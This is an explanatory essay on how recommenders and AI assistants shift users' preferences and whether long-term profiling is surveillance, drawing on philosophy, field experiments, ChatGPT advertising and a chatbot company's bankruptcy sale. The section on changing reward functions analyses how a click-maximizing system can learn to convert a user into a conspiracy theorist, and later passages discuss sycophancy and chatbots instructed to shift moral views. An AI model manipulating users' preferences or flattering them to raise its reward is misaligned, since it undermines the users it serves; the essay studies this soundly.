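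## Whose preferences count if the system changes them?

An interview about someone's ideal feed records what they want that day, but a profile kept for ten years has to keep up with a person who changes, and the service is one cause of those changes. If a music service plays a 16-year-old little but metal because they already like it, it will have helped form the taste they have at 26. A preference shift is a change in a person's preferences, whether or not the system caused it. A service can keep its profile current by giving recent choices more weight, but this method doesn't distinguish tastes the listener acquired from the service's playlists from tastes they developed on their own.

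### Choosing for a changing self

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and in middle age he does ask. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem for an AI assistant. Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food.

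Many people would side with Alice's first instruction, because a craving soon passes. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observes that we readily favour the earlier preference when someone is tempted, but less readily when the change is deep and lasting. The two-selves model of the viewer who can't stop scrolling covers only passing impulses, so it doesn't help with the Russian, whose new outlook may last for the rest of his life.

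L. A. Paul calls events "transformative experiences" if they change a person's core values and nobody can fully imagine them beforehand. Pettigrew's example is adopting a child. Suppose a woman spends her free time with close friends and at an evening club for disabled adults. She prefers this life to parenthood, but she knows that if she adopted a child, she would come to prefer being a parent. The usual rule in decision theory is to choose what one most prefers, but what she most prefers depends on whether she is asked before or after adopting. Pettigrew writes in *Choosing for Changing Selves I* that he took up the problem after spending a long time deciding whether to adopt a child himself.

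Pettigrew's answer is to treat a person as a group of successive selves and to choose by a weighted average of their preferences. Suppose the woman rates her present life at 7 out of 10 and parenthood at 4, but as a parent would rate parenthood at 9. If she stayed childless, she would go on rating that life at 7. If we ignore her past selves and give her present self a weight of $w$, adoption scores $4w + 9(1-w)$, which is more than 7 only if $w$ is below 0.4. The choice therefore depends on the weights, and Pettigrew acknowledges that it is hard to say how to set them or whether past selves should have any weight. Averaging the ratings also assumes that a 9 would mean the same to her as a parent as it does now.

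Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, argues that what a person would think of a life if they never led it is irrelevant to whether leading it would be prudent. The low opinion of parenthood that the woman would have kept by staying childless is then no reason against adopting. A recommender that followed this principle would ignore what its user would have thought without it, although that may be the opinion we most want.

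Pettigrew and Bykvist write about people choosing for themselves, but a service chooses for somebody else. If its builders score it partly on how satisfied its users will be in future, it can raise its score by making them easier to satisfy.

### When changing the user pays

Carroll and colleagues make this worry precise. In the standard mathematics of AI decision-making, one fixed reward function scores everything the system does. In their version, the person is in some "cognitive state" at each step, which covers their preferences, beliefs and mood, and each state has its own reward function. The system's action can change the state. A designer then has to decide which state's reward function should score each step. One natural choice is to use whichever preferences the person has at the time:

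$$U = r_1(x_1) + r_2(x_2) + \dots + r_H(x_H)$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $x_1$ is the system's action at the first step together with the situations before and after it, and $r_1$ is the reward function that belongs to the person's cognitive state at that step. The later terms follow the same pattern, so the reward function can differ from one step to the next.

In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. By his natural preferences, being left alone is worth +10 a step and seeing the material is worth −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, for whom more of it is worth +100 and being left alone is worth −100. If the system stops showing it, he returns to his natural state.

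Over three steps, pushing conspiracies scores −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, while leaving Bob alone scores +30. Over $H$ steps, the totals are $100H - 200$ and $10H$, so changing Bob pays from the third step onwards. The result depends on which preferences the designer uses for scoring:

| Preferences that score all three steps | Leave Bob alone | Push conspiracies at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's natural preferences | +30 | −300 |
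| Bob's altered preferences | −300 | +300 |
| Whichever he has at each step | +30 | +100 |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems implicitly use the rule in the last row when they are trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximize total reward. Such a system usually counts each click as a reward, and people click according to what they want at that moment. Converting Bob is one way to raise the total, so the system can learn to do it without anyone programming it to.

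The researchers also prove a more general result for cases where a person can have two sets of preferences and the change from one to the other is irreversible. If the best average reward without the change is lower than what the system can get after it, then changing the person is optimal over a long enough period, however much they object at first. Planning only two steps ahead would protect Bob, because changing him wouldn't increase the total reward in that time. But a system that considers only the next click will serve clickbait, because the user's loss of trust comes later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

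Even if Bob really gets +100 from each conspiracy video, this shows that the system has done him good only if natural Bob's and altered Bob's scores are on the same scale. That assumption was also a problem for the adoption sum. Letting natural Bob report a bigger loss to protect himself would not help, since altered Bob could report a bigger gain in return.

Carroll and colleagues then apply the same numbers to a different example. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want the nudge when she is tired, but once she has exercised, she wants the trainer to nudge her in future, even when she is tired. This case is mathematically identical to Bob's, so any rule based only on the numbers must give the same answer for both. Yet many people would think that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the recommender should leave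 Bob alone.

### Preference lock-in

A designer might try to remove the incentive to change people by scoring everything by their initial preferences. The system then leaves Bob alone if he begins in his natural state, but keeps feeding him conspiracies if he is already a conspiracy theorist when he signs up. If he then drifts back to his natural state, the best action by the original scores is to convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot fitted to a man named Charlie while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

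Updating the profile doesn't necessarily free the person from the system's influence. If the company asks Bob again after a year of conspiracy content, he will say that he wants more. His new answer is sincere and up to date, but the system helped to produce it.

Serving someone's initial preferences can change them. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he does nothing about it. His assistant can motivate him to start, but he will hate living as a poet. If the assistant follows his initial preferences, it should get him writing and keep him at it, even though he would then rate every step at −10.

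### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for scoring an AI system's behaviour, each a possible definition of alignment with the user.

| Preferences that score the system | How the rule fails |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each step | It rewards converting Bob, if the system looks three or more steps ahead |
| Those the person has at the end | It rewards converting Bob at once, since his first objection no longer counts |
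| Those the person had at the start | It locks the person in, and it pushes Derek into poetry |
| Those the person would have had without the system | It gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and it still pushes Derek |
| Those the person has at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | It often allows only inaction |
| Those the person has now, ignoring all later steps | It rewards clickbait |
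| One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to know which set is correct, and the rule can still push Derek |
| Every set the person could come to have, none of which may rate the result below inaction | It allows only inaction for both Bob and Diana |

Scoring a system by the user's final preferences resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate a reply after reading it. By then the reply may already have flattered or persuaded them, which may help explain sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

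The last rule in the table is the researchers' own proposal. The system may influence people only if every version of the person would do at least as well as if the system did nothing, judged by that version's own preferences. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that could not be made better for any version without making it worse for another. This is safe, but one dissenting version can block a policy, and a therapy chatbot or language tutor that could never change anyone who might object would be of little use.

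Several of the rules also require the designer to know how the person would have developed without the system. Nobody can observe this for someone who has used an assistant daily since the age of 15.

These failures come from small invented examples. They show that none of the eight rules works in every case, but a rule could still work in some. One that is too cautious for a tutor might suit a news feed. Carroll and colleagues also point out that people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it. But people rely on knowing more about their friends than a set of scores, and a system would need some of that knowledge too.

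### Preferences about how one changes

The scores don't reflect that Diana may want to become someone who enjoys exercise, while Bob doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist. These are meta-preferences, preferences about one's own preferences and how they change. Carroll and colleagues concede that their framework cannot express them directly.

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that only meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences, can separate welcome changes in a person's tastes from unwelcome ones. One of the two writers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out, so a system that protected his existing tastes would fail him. People may also care how a change comes about, and might be happy to acquire a new taste by exploring but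 not through a company's covert effort. Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender predict how an item would change a user and ask for consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show people what it has inferred, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and ask whether they recognise it.

An obvious objection to relying on meta-preferences is that they can change too. Pettigrew notes that a woman who adopts a child will probably come to prefer having a parent's preferences, so which preferences she would rather have depends on when she is asked. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could first change a user's meta-preferences and then change the user's preferences with their approval.

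One reply is that meta-preferences, or preferences about what to prefer, are usually more stable. Walking past a burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. If so, relying on meta-preferences helps with ordinary shifts but not with conversions that change preferences and meta-preferences together. Preferences about how one's views are changed may be more durable still. A socialist and a conservative can both object to a feed that quietly changes people's politics, so someone who moved from one side to the other might keep the objection. However, someone who has converted might forgive any method that led them to what they now believe is the truth.

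Asking for approval afterwards is a weak safeguard, because the change itself can produce the approval. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push someone into adopting a child. The new parent loves the child and, on learning what happened, is glad of it. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had raised the same worry about judging nudges by whether people approve of them later. In a separate paper on nudges, Pettigrew looks for a better test in his weighted average of a person's selves, which also counts the earlier self's preferences. Asking only beforehand has the opposite fault, because it lets the earlier self block any change, and someone who always refused would be stuck with the preferences they already had.

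In practice, designers also can't ask users to consent to a change that they can't predict themselves. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a "sleep reminder" campaign that a short-video platform ran to reduce late-night use. The campaign raised late-night engagement by 14.75%. A consent notice based on the designers' expectations would have described the opposite effect.

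### Simulated users

Much of the research on preference shift uses simulated people. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, turned three effects from psychology into equations. The simplest is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. If $\pi_t$ is a list of numbers describing a person's tastes and $v_t$ describes the item they see, then

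$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + \gamma (v_t - \pi_t)$$

Each item moves the person's tastes a fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards it. With $\gamma = 0.1$, twenty consecutive sports videos would take a viewer who dislikes sport about 88% of the way to a sports fan's tastes. Because the equation assumes that recommendations change people's tastes, a simulation built on it cannot test whether they do.

The other two effects lead to different predictions. Under operant conditioning, the viewer comes to like sport more if the videos are better than they expected, and less if they are worse. Under hedonic adaptation, their enjoyment returns to its usual level whatever the system shows them. Laboratory studies give some support to each. In one that Curmei and colleagues review, each extra showing of an invented product raised people's liking for its proportions by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by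 only 0.03 when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar it was. They also report that audits of real recommenders have not found the extremism and polarisation that theoretical models predict.

*SimUSER* (2025) replaces equations with 50 simulated users run by a language model. When a recommender offered them only action and horror films, they began to rate those genres higher, especially after more than 20 pages of recommendations. The simulation can therefore reproduce the exposure effect, but this is not evidence that people respond the same way, particularly since language models learn from text that may describe the effect.

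### Field experiments with recommender systems

Experiments on people measure behaviour more often than taste. In *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022), recommending an item raised the probability that people consumed it by 1.2 percentage points beyond the effect of bringing it to their attention. But a recommendation also carries information, so someone who tries a film because the system predicts they will like it may have the same tastes as before.

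Lasting changes in behaviour are ambiguous as well. The increase after the sleep reminders lasted for weeks beyond the end of the experiment. Luo and colleagues found that the recommender had learned from what people did during the campaign and changed what it showed them. The increase may therefore have lasted more because the algorithm had changed than because users' tastes had.

The best evidence that a deployed feed can change what people think comes from an experiment on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who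 switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. The switch also made users more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime, which is closer to a change in preference than in belief.

The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, an announcement of the study, suggests that partisan identities may take longer than a few weeks to shift. On average, political views moved in one direction, which suggests that the cause was mainly the disproportionately conservative content the algorithm promoted rather than its tailoring to each user.

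Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on opinions. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is partly because people kept following the conservative activists the algorithm had led them to, and so kept seeing their posts. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found that switching off the algorithm did not change political attitudes. The result on X suggests that the algorithm may still have influenced those attitudes before it was switched off. However, the two groups on X differed from the start. About three quarters of participants were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest were using the chronological one. People who avoid a default may respond differently from those who accept it.

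If the effects persist, they are a problem for rules that rely on what people would have wanted without the system. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob returns to his natural state as soon as the system stops. But an engineer who turned off X's algorithm for seven weeks to learn its users' natural opinions would have been observing people the algorithm had already influenced.

### Experiments with chatbots

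Chatbots can shift people's moral judgements when someone instructs them to. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were and then discuss some of them with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings. For acts that participants had judged harshly, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 on a nine-point scale, and it was 6.81 two weeks later among the 47 who returned.

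The chatbot was told to lower high ratings and raise low ones, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people repeat them. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. But the comparison acts started near the middle of the scale, at 5.58, so their stable ratings are only weak evidence that the chatbot caused the change. Even if the whole effect is real, it shows what a chatbot can do when instructed to persuade, which may differ from what ordinary assistants do.

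Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, worked with OpenAI to test everyday use. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose AI to discuss a personal issue rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could choose both.) The researchers had randomly assigned the topics of conversation, and the shift depended on them:

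| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The groups were further apart at the start than random assignment would usually leave them, possibly because some of the 2,539 people who enrolled dropped out or were excluded. Shi and colleagues adjusted for starting preferences and still found the difference, but they could not adjust for everything that might distinguish those who stayed. They also measured what people said they would choose, not whom they turned to.

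Some of this shift may be learning. In two shorter experiments by the same researchers, people spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who talked to the AI would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person. People also rated the AI's emotional support higher than they had expected to. If they had underestimated it, their new preference is better informed, and so closer to a considered preference. But in the month-long study, people whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were also more likely to choose AI at the end, and people can feel validated without getting good support.

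In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of validation in a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Participants discussed personal matters with a chatbot that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, while a control group had no chatbot. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the affirming one narrowed the gap between people's inclination to ask friends and family for advice and their inclination to ask AI by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Those who used it were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. The chatbots kept no memory between conversations, so these shifts happened without a user profile, and the experiment could not show whether a profile would have made them larger.

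## Is long-term preference profiling a form of surveillance?

An assistant with memory may keep what its user tells it for years, and a recommender may log everything its user watches. Critics often call this surveillance. Whether they are right depends partly on how they define the word, because the same profile counts as surveillance under some of the main definitions but not others.

### What counts as surveillance

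The sociologist David Lyon, in *Surveillance Studies* (2007), defines surveillance as focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details in order to influence, manage, protect or direct people. This definition doesn't require secrecy or ill will, and Lyon stresses that people watch others to care for them as well as to control them. A parent with a baby monitor meets it, and so does a recommender that logs every session and uses the log to influence what the viewer watches next. An assistant with memory is a less clear case. A program that regularly goes back over a user's chats is systematic and routine, but if the assistant uses the results only to keep its answers short, it is hardly managing anyone. It comes closer to surveillance once it uses the profile to steer the user, for example towards an earlier bedtime.

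Lyon's definition covers so much benign watching that meeting it is not in itself a criticism. People who complain of surveillance usually mean monitoring that happens regardless of what the watched person wants. By this narrower definition, a company that keeps building a profile after a user switches memory off is engaged in surveillance, but an assistant that remembers a user's diet at their request is not. Memory that is on by default falls in between, because the company will stop if the user asks but started without finding out what the user wanted. In the study of donated ChatGPT memories, users had asked for only about 4% of the entries.

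Monitoring outside the service is harder to reconcile with users' wishes. *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector* (Buchodi, 2026) describes code that companies advertising on ChatGPT install on their own websites. The code sends OpenAI details of the page a visitor is viewing and an identifier linked to the visitor's ChatGPT account. Buchodi, who writes a security blog, reproduced this on a phone and found 936 advertisers' trackers in several months of recorded traffic. The published data included a field recording that the user had allowed "analytics", so the system does check for some form of permission. But a person browsing an online shoe shop has little reason to suspect that the maker of their chatbot is learning about the visit.

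Profit is central to Shoshana Zuboff's definition of surveillance capitalism in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). As Olof-Ors and Smit (2025) summarise it in *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust*, companies collect and combine the traces people leave online, predict what each person will do, and earn money when advertisers use the predictions. Zuboff does not object to every use of behavioural data. In her history of Google, engineers first used search logs to improve search, which benefited the people who had produced the data. Surveillance capitalism began, in her account, when Google took data that the service did not need and used it to predict which advertisements people would click.

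By this definition, a profile that only improves its user's service is not surveillance, however intimate it is. The same sentence in ChatGPT's memory could count as surveillance for a free user who sees personalised advertisements but not for a subscriber who sees none. That will seem odd to anyone who objects to the company having the sentence at all. Still, Zuboff identifies a real motive to collect more than a service needs. Olof-Ors and Smit argue that human-like chatbots serve this motive well because people confide in something that feels like a friend, though they did not measure disclosure themselves. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviews the psychological research and reports that rapport encourages people to disclose more, while discomfort with a human-like machine sometimes makes them hold back.

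### If only a machine reads the data

In 2005 the American judge Richard Posner argued that a computer search of people's communications cannot invade their privacy, because a computer is not sentient. For years Google gave a similar defence of the software that scanned Gmail messages to choose advertisements.

The philosopher Kevin Macnish imagines someone who leaves a diary in a café and returns to find it in a stranger's hands. If the stranger hasn't opened it, Macnish argues, the owner has temporarily lost control of the diary but has not lost any privacy. On this view, a company could store a million diaries on its servers without reducing anyone's privacy until somebody read one.

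Register and colleagues distinguish weak access, which is acquiring someone's personal information, from strong access, in which another subject perceives or understands it. A camera whose footage nobody watches has only weak access. Whether an AI assistant has strong access depends on what understanding requires. Macnish and the philosophers Eldon Soifer and David Elliott hold that an observer must grasp what the information means, and Register and colleagues think AI agents may meet that test relatively soon. If strong access requires conscious experience, they think AI agents are less likely to have it, but still could.

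A recommender's profile, a list of several hundred numbers, is much like the unopened diary because no person or program has to interpret it as a description of anyone. The comparison is weaker for an assistant that can discuss its user's marriage and point out that he described the same quarrel differently in March.

Opponents answer that a machine can harm people without understanding anything. The legal scholar Ryan Calo argued in 2011 that people suffer a privacy harm when information about them is unexpectedly used against them, even if no human sees it. Register and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that uses personal information to reject a mortgage application. Macnish can accept that this is harmful and still deny that the applicant has lost privacy. The disagreement is then partly about the meaning of "privacy", since both sides could support the same restrictions on lenders.

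In *Data and Goliath* (2015), security expert Bruce Schneier makes the more practical objection that a computer keeps a record someone else can open later. He contrasts this with undressing in front of a dog, which people don't mind because the dog can't tell anyone what it saw. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media article, refers to the outlet's earlier reporting that contractors read real users' ChatGPT prompts.

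If a company could guarantee that no person would ever read the record, that would be valuable. Register and colleagues suggest that people too ashamed to confide in a human therapist might accept "accessless" care from a machine. Posner's argument therefore supports keeping people out of the records, but it does little to justify collecting more of them.

### Inferences from freely given facts

In 2012 the journalist Charles Duhigg reported in *The New York Times* that the American retailer Target used purchases of about 25 products, such as unscented lotion and mineral supplements, to estimate which of its customers were pregnant. The customers had bought the products openly but had not told Target whether they were pregnant.

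Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Right to Privacy* (1975) suggests that Target did nothing wrong by inferring from her purchases that a customer was pregnant. Thomson argues that nobody has a right that a particular fact about them stay unknown, only rights against certain ways of finding out, such as listening through a wall. Jakob Mainz (2022) defends what he calls the Inference Principle, which holds that anyone who obtained information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating a right to privacy. The principle fits much of ordinary life. If someone stops ordering wine, a colleague who notices may guess why, and nobody can reasonably demand that the colleague not think about it.

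Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson argued in 2019 that people who make one fact public can keep a claim to privacy over what others infer from it, since they may never have meant to reveal those further facts. Register and colleagues imagine a doctor who can read minds and would therefore learn things that patients had decided not to mention. An assistant that inferred depression from a user's tone of voice would raise the same worry, even though the user had spoken to it willingly.

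Mainz could reply that any wrong lies in what happens after the inference. A correct guess exposes nothing while it stays in someone's head, but coupons for cots sent to a shared address can expose a pregnancy. This defence suits the colleague, who can't help noticing, better than it suits Target, which paid statisticians to find out what its customers had not told it and then stored the answers. Thomson's own view leaves room for an objection to Target's conduct, because deliberately running a model over someone's purchases is a way of finding out. However, the objection can't cover every inference, since few vegetarians would mind an assistant concluding that they don't want a steakhouse and most would be annoyed if it failed to.

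False inferences raise a separate problem. In *Doxastic Wronging* (2019), Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder describe a recovering alcoholic who stays sober at a party but comes home with wine that another guest spilled on their sleeve. Their spouse smells it and concludes that they have relapsed. The evidence is good, but Basu and Schroeder think the belief itself wrongs the person. Critics reply that beliefs should be judged only by the evidence for them, so the spouse has made an innocent mistake.

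An assistant may not have beliefs in the sense this debate requires. But if it mistakenly saves "User has started drinking again" and adapts its replies accordingly, the user receives the same painful treatment as the person in Basu and Schroeder's example, possibly for years. That person can see the mistake in their spouse's face and explain, but a user who never opens the profile doesn't get that chance.

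### Adding up harmless facts

Daniel Solove's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006) lists aggregation as a privacy problem of its own. Facts that reveal little separately can reveal a great deal together, including things the person never expected anyone to learn. Probability theory shows how this happens. Suppose 2% of users have some condition, and a certain harmless habit is 1.5 times as common among people who have it as among people who don't. Learning that a user has the habit multiplies the odds that they have the condition by 1.5. With $n$ independent habits of this kind,

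$$\text{odds after } n \text{ clues} = \frac{0.02}{0.98} \times 1.5^{\,n}$$

| Clues that point to the condition | Probability that the user has it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 54% |
| 15 | 90% |

No single clue raises the probability by more than about ten percentage points, so a user who considers each disclosure separately will never see a good reason to stop disclosing. Real clues overlap, and some lower the probability, so it usually rises more slowly. But a profile kept for years can contain thousands of clues.

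Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel tested this kind of prediction in 2013 with the Facebook "likes" of about 58,000 volunteers. Given one gay man and one straight man, their model correctly identified which was which 88% of the time. Obvious evidence was rarely available, since fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked pages explicitly about being gay.

Someone who accepts Mainz's principle can rightly say that the prediction is only inference again, in smaller steps, but a collection can be troubling even when nobody infers anything from it. A neighbour who sees a woman leave for work has done nothing to her. But if he writes down every departure and return for a year, she has reason to be alarmed before he draws any conclusion, because he, or anyone who stole his notebook, could look up a day that she has forgotten herself.

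The legal scholar Orin Kerr raised a different objection in 2012, when American judges were considering whether long police tracking could violate rights that brief tracking did not. He asked how a court could say when a violation begins if no single observation is one. Companies would have the same trouble saying when a chat history becomes too long. This is a serious problem for a judge who has to decide whether a past act was lawful, but less so for a company, which can choose to keep chats for six months even if the exact cutoff is arbitrary.

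### Does it matter if the watched person benefits?

Few people call it surveillance when doctors keep patients' records for decades, or when old friends remember things about us that we would like to forget. A doctor who forgot a patient's allergies between visits would be worse, and many users would say the same of an assistant that forgot their preferences.

The definitions differ on how much benefit matters. Lyon includes protection among the purposes of surveillance, so watching someone for their own good can still count as surveillance, though it may well be justified. If surveillance means ignoring a person's wishes, then a mother who reads her adult son's diary to help him is spying on him, however much he gains. Of these definitions, Zuboff's depends most on who benefits.

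Being known by a friend is also arguably no loss of privacy, or at least not one to regret. Charles Fried in 1968 and James Rachels in 1975 argued that privacy matters because it lets people have different kinds of relationship. We become close to someone partly by telling them what we don't tell others. A user who confides in an assistant and gets better advice as a result may be using their privacy in the way Fried and Rachels valued.

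A profile can match a friend's knowledge in some respects. Youyou Wu, Kosinski and Stillwell reported in 2015 that a model could predict people's answers to a personality questionnaire from their Facebook likes. With about 70 likes, it did better than a friend or housemate, and with about 300 it did better than a spouse. The comparison covers only personality, which is one part of knowing someone, and it somewhat favours the model because the friends and relatives filled in a much shorter questionnaire.

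Friendship also has safeguards that a profile lacks. Friends usually know each other's secrets, so both have a reason to be discreet. Their memories fade, and nobody can copy them to a server. A doctor reveals little in return but has a professional duty of confidentiality and can lose their licence for breaking it. Anyone who buys the doctor's practice and its records takes on the same duty. An assistant's user relies mostly on general privacy law and on terms that the company wrote and can revise.

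Philip Pettit, a political philosopher, argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could stop being kind at any time. Andrew Roberts applied this idea to privacy in 2015, arguing that someone who knows a lot about a person gains power over them, and that the person is worse off for being exposed to that power even if nobody uses it. An old friend has this power too, which suggests that the argument is too broad. But people can usually judge their friends' loyalty from long experience, and a friend who betrays them loses the friendship. Users have less evidence for judging a company, and a change in its policy can expose millions of them at once.

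Benefits can justify a lot of monitoring, but only for the use that produces them. A patient who is glad that her doctor remembers her allergies has not agreed to let a drug company contact her about them. This is close to the central idea of contextual integrity.

### Following one health worry

Helen Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity most fully in *Privacy in Context* (2010). On her account, information is private when it flows according to the norms of the setting it came from, even if it isn't secret or under the person's control. Describing a flow means stating whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and under what rule it passes. If a change in any of these breaks the setting's norms, Nissenbaum treats the new flow as suspect. She then asks whether it is still acceptable because of how well it serves the setting's purposes,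 such as patients' health in medicine, and other important values.

Suppose a man tells his assistant that his heart sometimes races at night. The worry may later turn up in several places:

| What happens | Who receives the information | What it is used for |
|---|---|---|
| He mentions the worry | The assistant | Answering his question |
| A later answer draws on it | The assistant, and anyone who sees the reply | Answering a different question |
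| An advertisement draws on it | The company's advertising system | Selling him something |
| The company sells the service | The new owner | Whatever the new owner's terms allow |

At the start he is both the subject and the sender, and he speaks willingly. But a chatbot is not quite a doctor, a friend or a search engine, so no settled norms say what it may do with his answer. Register and colleagues call AI agents new kinds of receivers for this reason. He probably expects something like a doctor's discretion, at least if the assistant replies like a doctor, and he certainly expects it to use what he says to answer him.

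Two months later he asks for a marathon training plan, and the assistant suggests that he see a doctor about his heart first. The subject and receiver are the same and the purpose is still his health, so most people would think this appropriate. It would be different if he asked for help with a budget while sharing his screen at work, and the assistant advised him to take on less because of his heart. His colleagues would then learn about his heart too. The assistant uses an accurate memory to help him in both cases, so accuracy and good intentions can't explain why only the second is a breach.

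### Which advertisements use past chats

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) described matching ads to the topic of a conversation, past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads. By August, OpenAI had expanded ads to eight more countries, and its *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced a launch in another 31. Only adults on the Free and Go plans see ads.

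Press accounts of the European launch of advertisements in ChatGPT contradicted one another. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, wrote that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats "doesn't come into it, at least not yet". Digiday reported that users who consented would get advertisements based on past chats and memory. Notebookcheck pointed out that people in most of Europe had nothing to consent to yet. Each account is correct for part of Europe. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* (October 2026), personalised advertisements are "not initially available" in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. That exception does not cover the United Kingdom, but OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) makes consent the basis for personalised advertising in all three.

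| Where the user lives | Can past chats affect which advertisements they see? |
|---|---|
| United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Mexico, Brazil, Japan, South Korea | Yes, if the settings for personalised advertisements and for past chats and memory are on |
| United Kingdom | Yes, but only if the user consents |
| EEA and Switzerland | Not at first. OpenAI uses the current chat and limited details such as location, time of day and device type |

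OpenAI does not say on its help page whether personalisation is on by default. In its February announcement, it listed past chats among the ordinary ways it chooses advertisements and said users could manage personalisation, which suggests that personalisation is on for Americans unless they turn it off.

OpenAI promises that advertisers never receive a user's chats or memories and that no advertisement appears near a conversation about health, so the man will see none beneath his question about his heart. But the help page does not rule out using that question to choose later advertisements. If he asks about sports watches in the spring, the system might choose an advertisement for one that monitors heart rhythm.

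Contextual integrity gives two reasons to disagree with a defender who says that such an advertisement reveals nothing because OpenAI already has the information and the watchmaker does not get it. First, OpenAI runs advertising on separate systems from the chat model, so information about his worry would reach a new receiver inside the company. Second, the rule would change, because he shared the information to get an answer and the company would be using it to make a sale.

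Advertisers might also learn something about users. Cox placed test advertisements in ChatGPT and found that advertisers can describe the kinds of conversation they want to appear in. A company that runs one advertisement aimed at people discussing sleep problems can make a fair guess about whoever clicks on it. Advertisers can also upload email addresses or phone numbers for OpenAI to match with its users, but they can target the people on a list only if it has at least 25,000 matches.

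Nissenbaum's method allows a breach of norms if the new flow of information does enough good. OpenAI argues that advertisements pay for access for people who can't afford a subscription, which is a real benefit. But the company also sells advertisements in France and Germany without using past chats. To justify using the man's old question, it would have to show how much more money advertisements raise when they draw on past chats.

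### When the service changes hands

Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for its platform, with an offer of more than $32 million. The buyer is less than a month old. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that a judge made Character.AI disclose that a New York investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind the buyer. The court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December.

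The buyer will receive user data along with the platform. Character.AI denies that this is "a sale of user data to a data buyer" and says the transfer lets people keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It has excluded the accounts and data of users under 18 from the transfer. In November, 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale. They put the number of American accounts at more than 21 million, including 2.1 million that belong to minors. The exclusion will protect only the minors the company has correctly identified.

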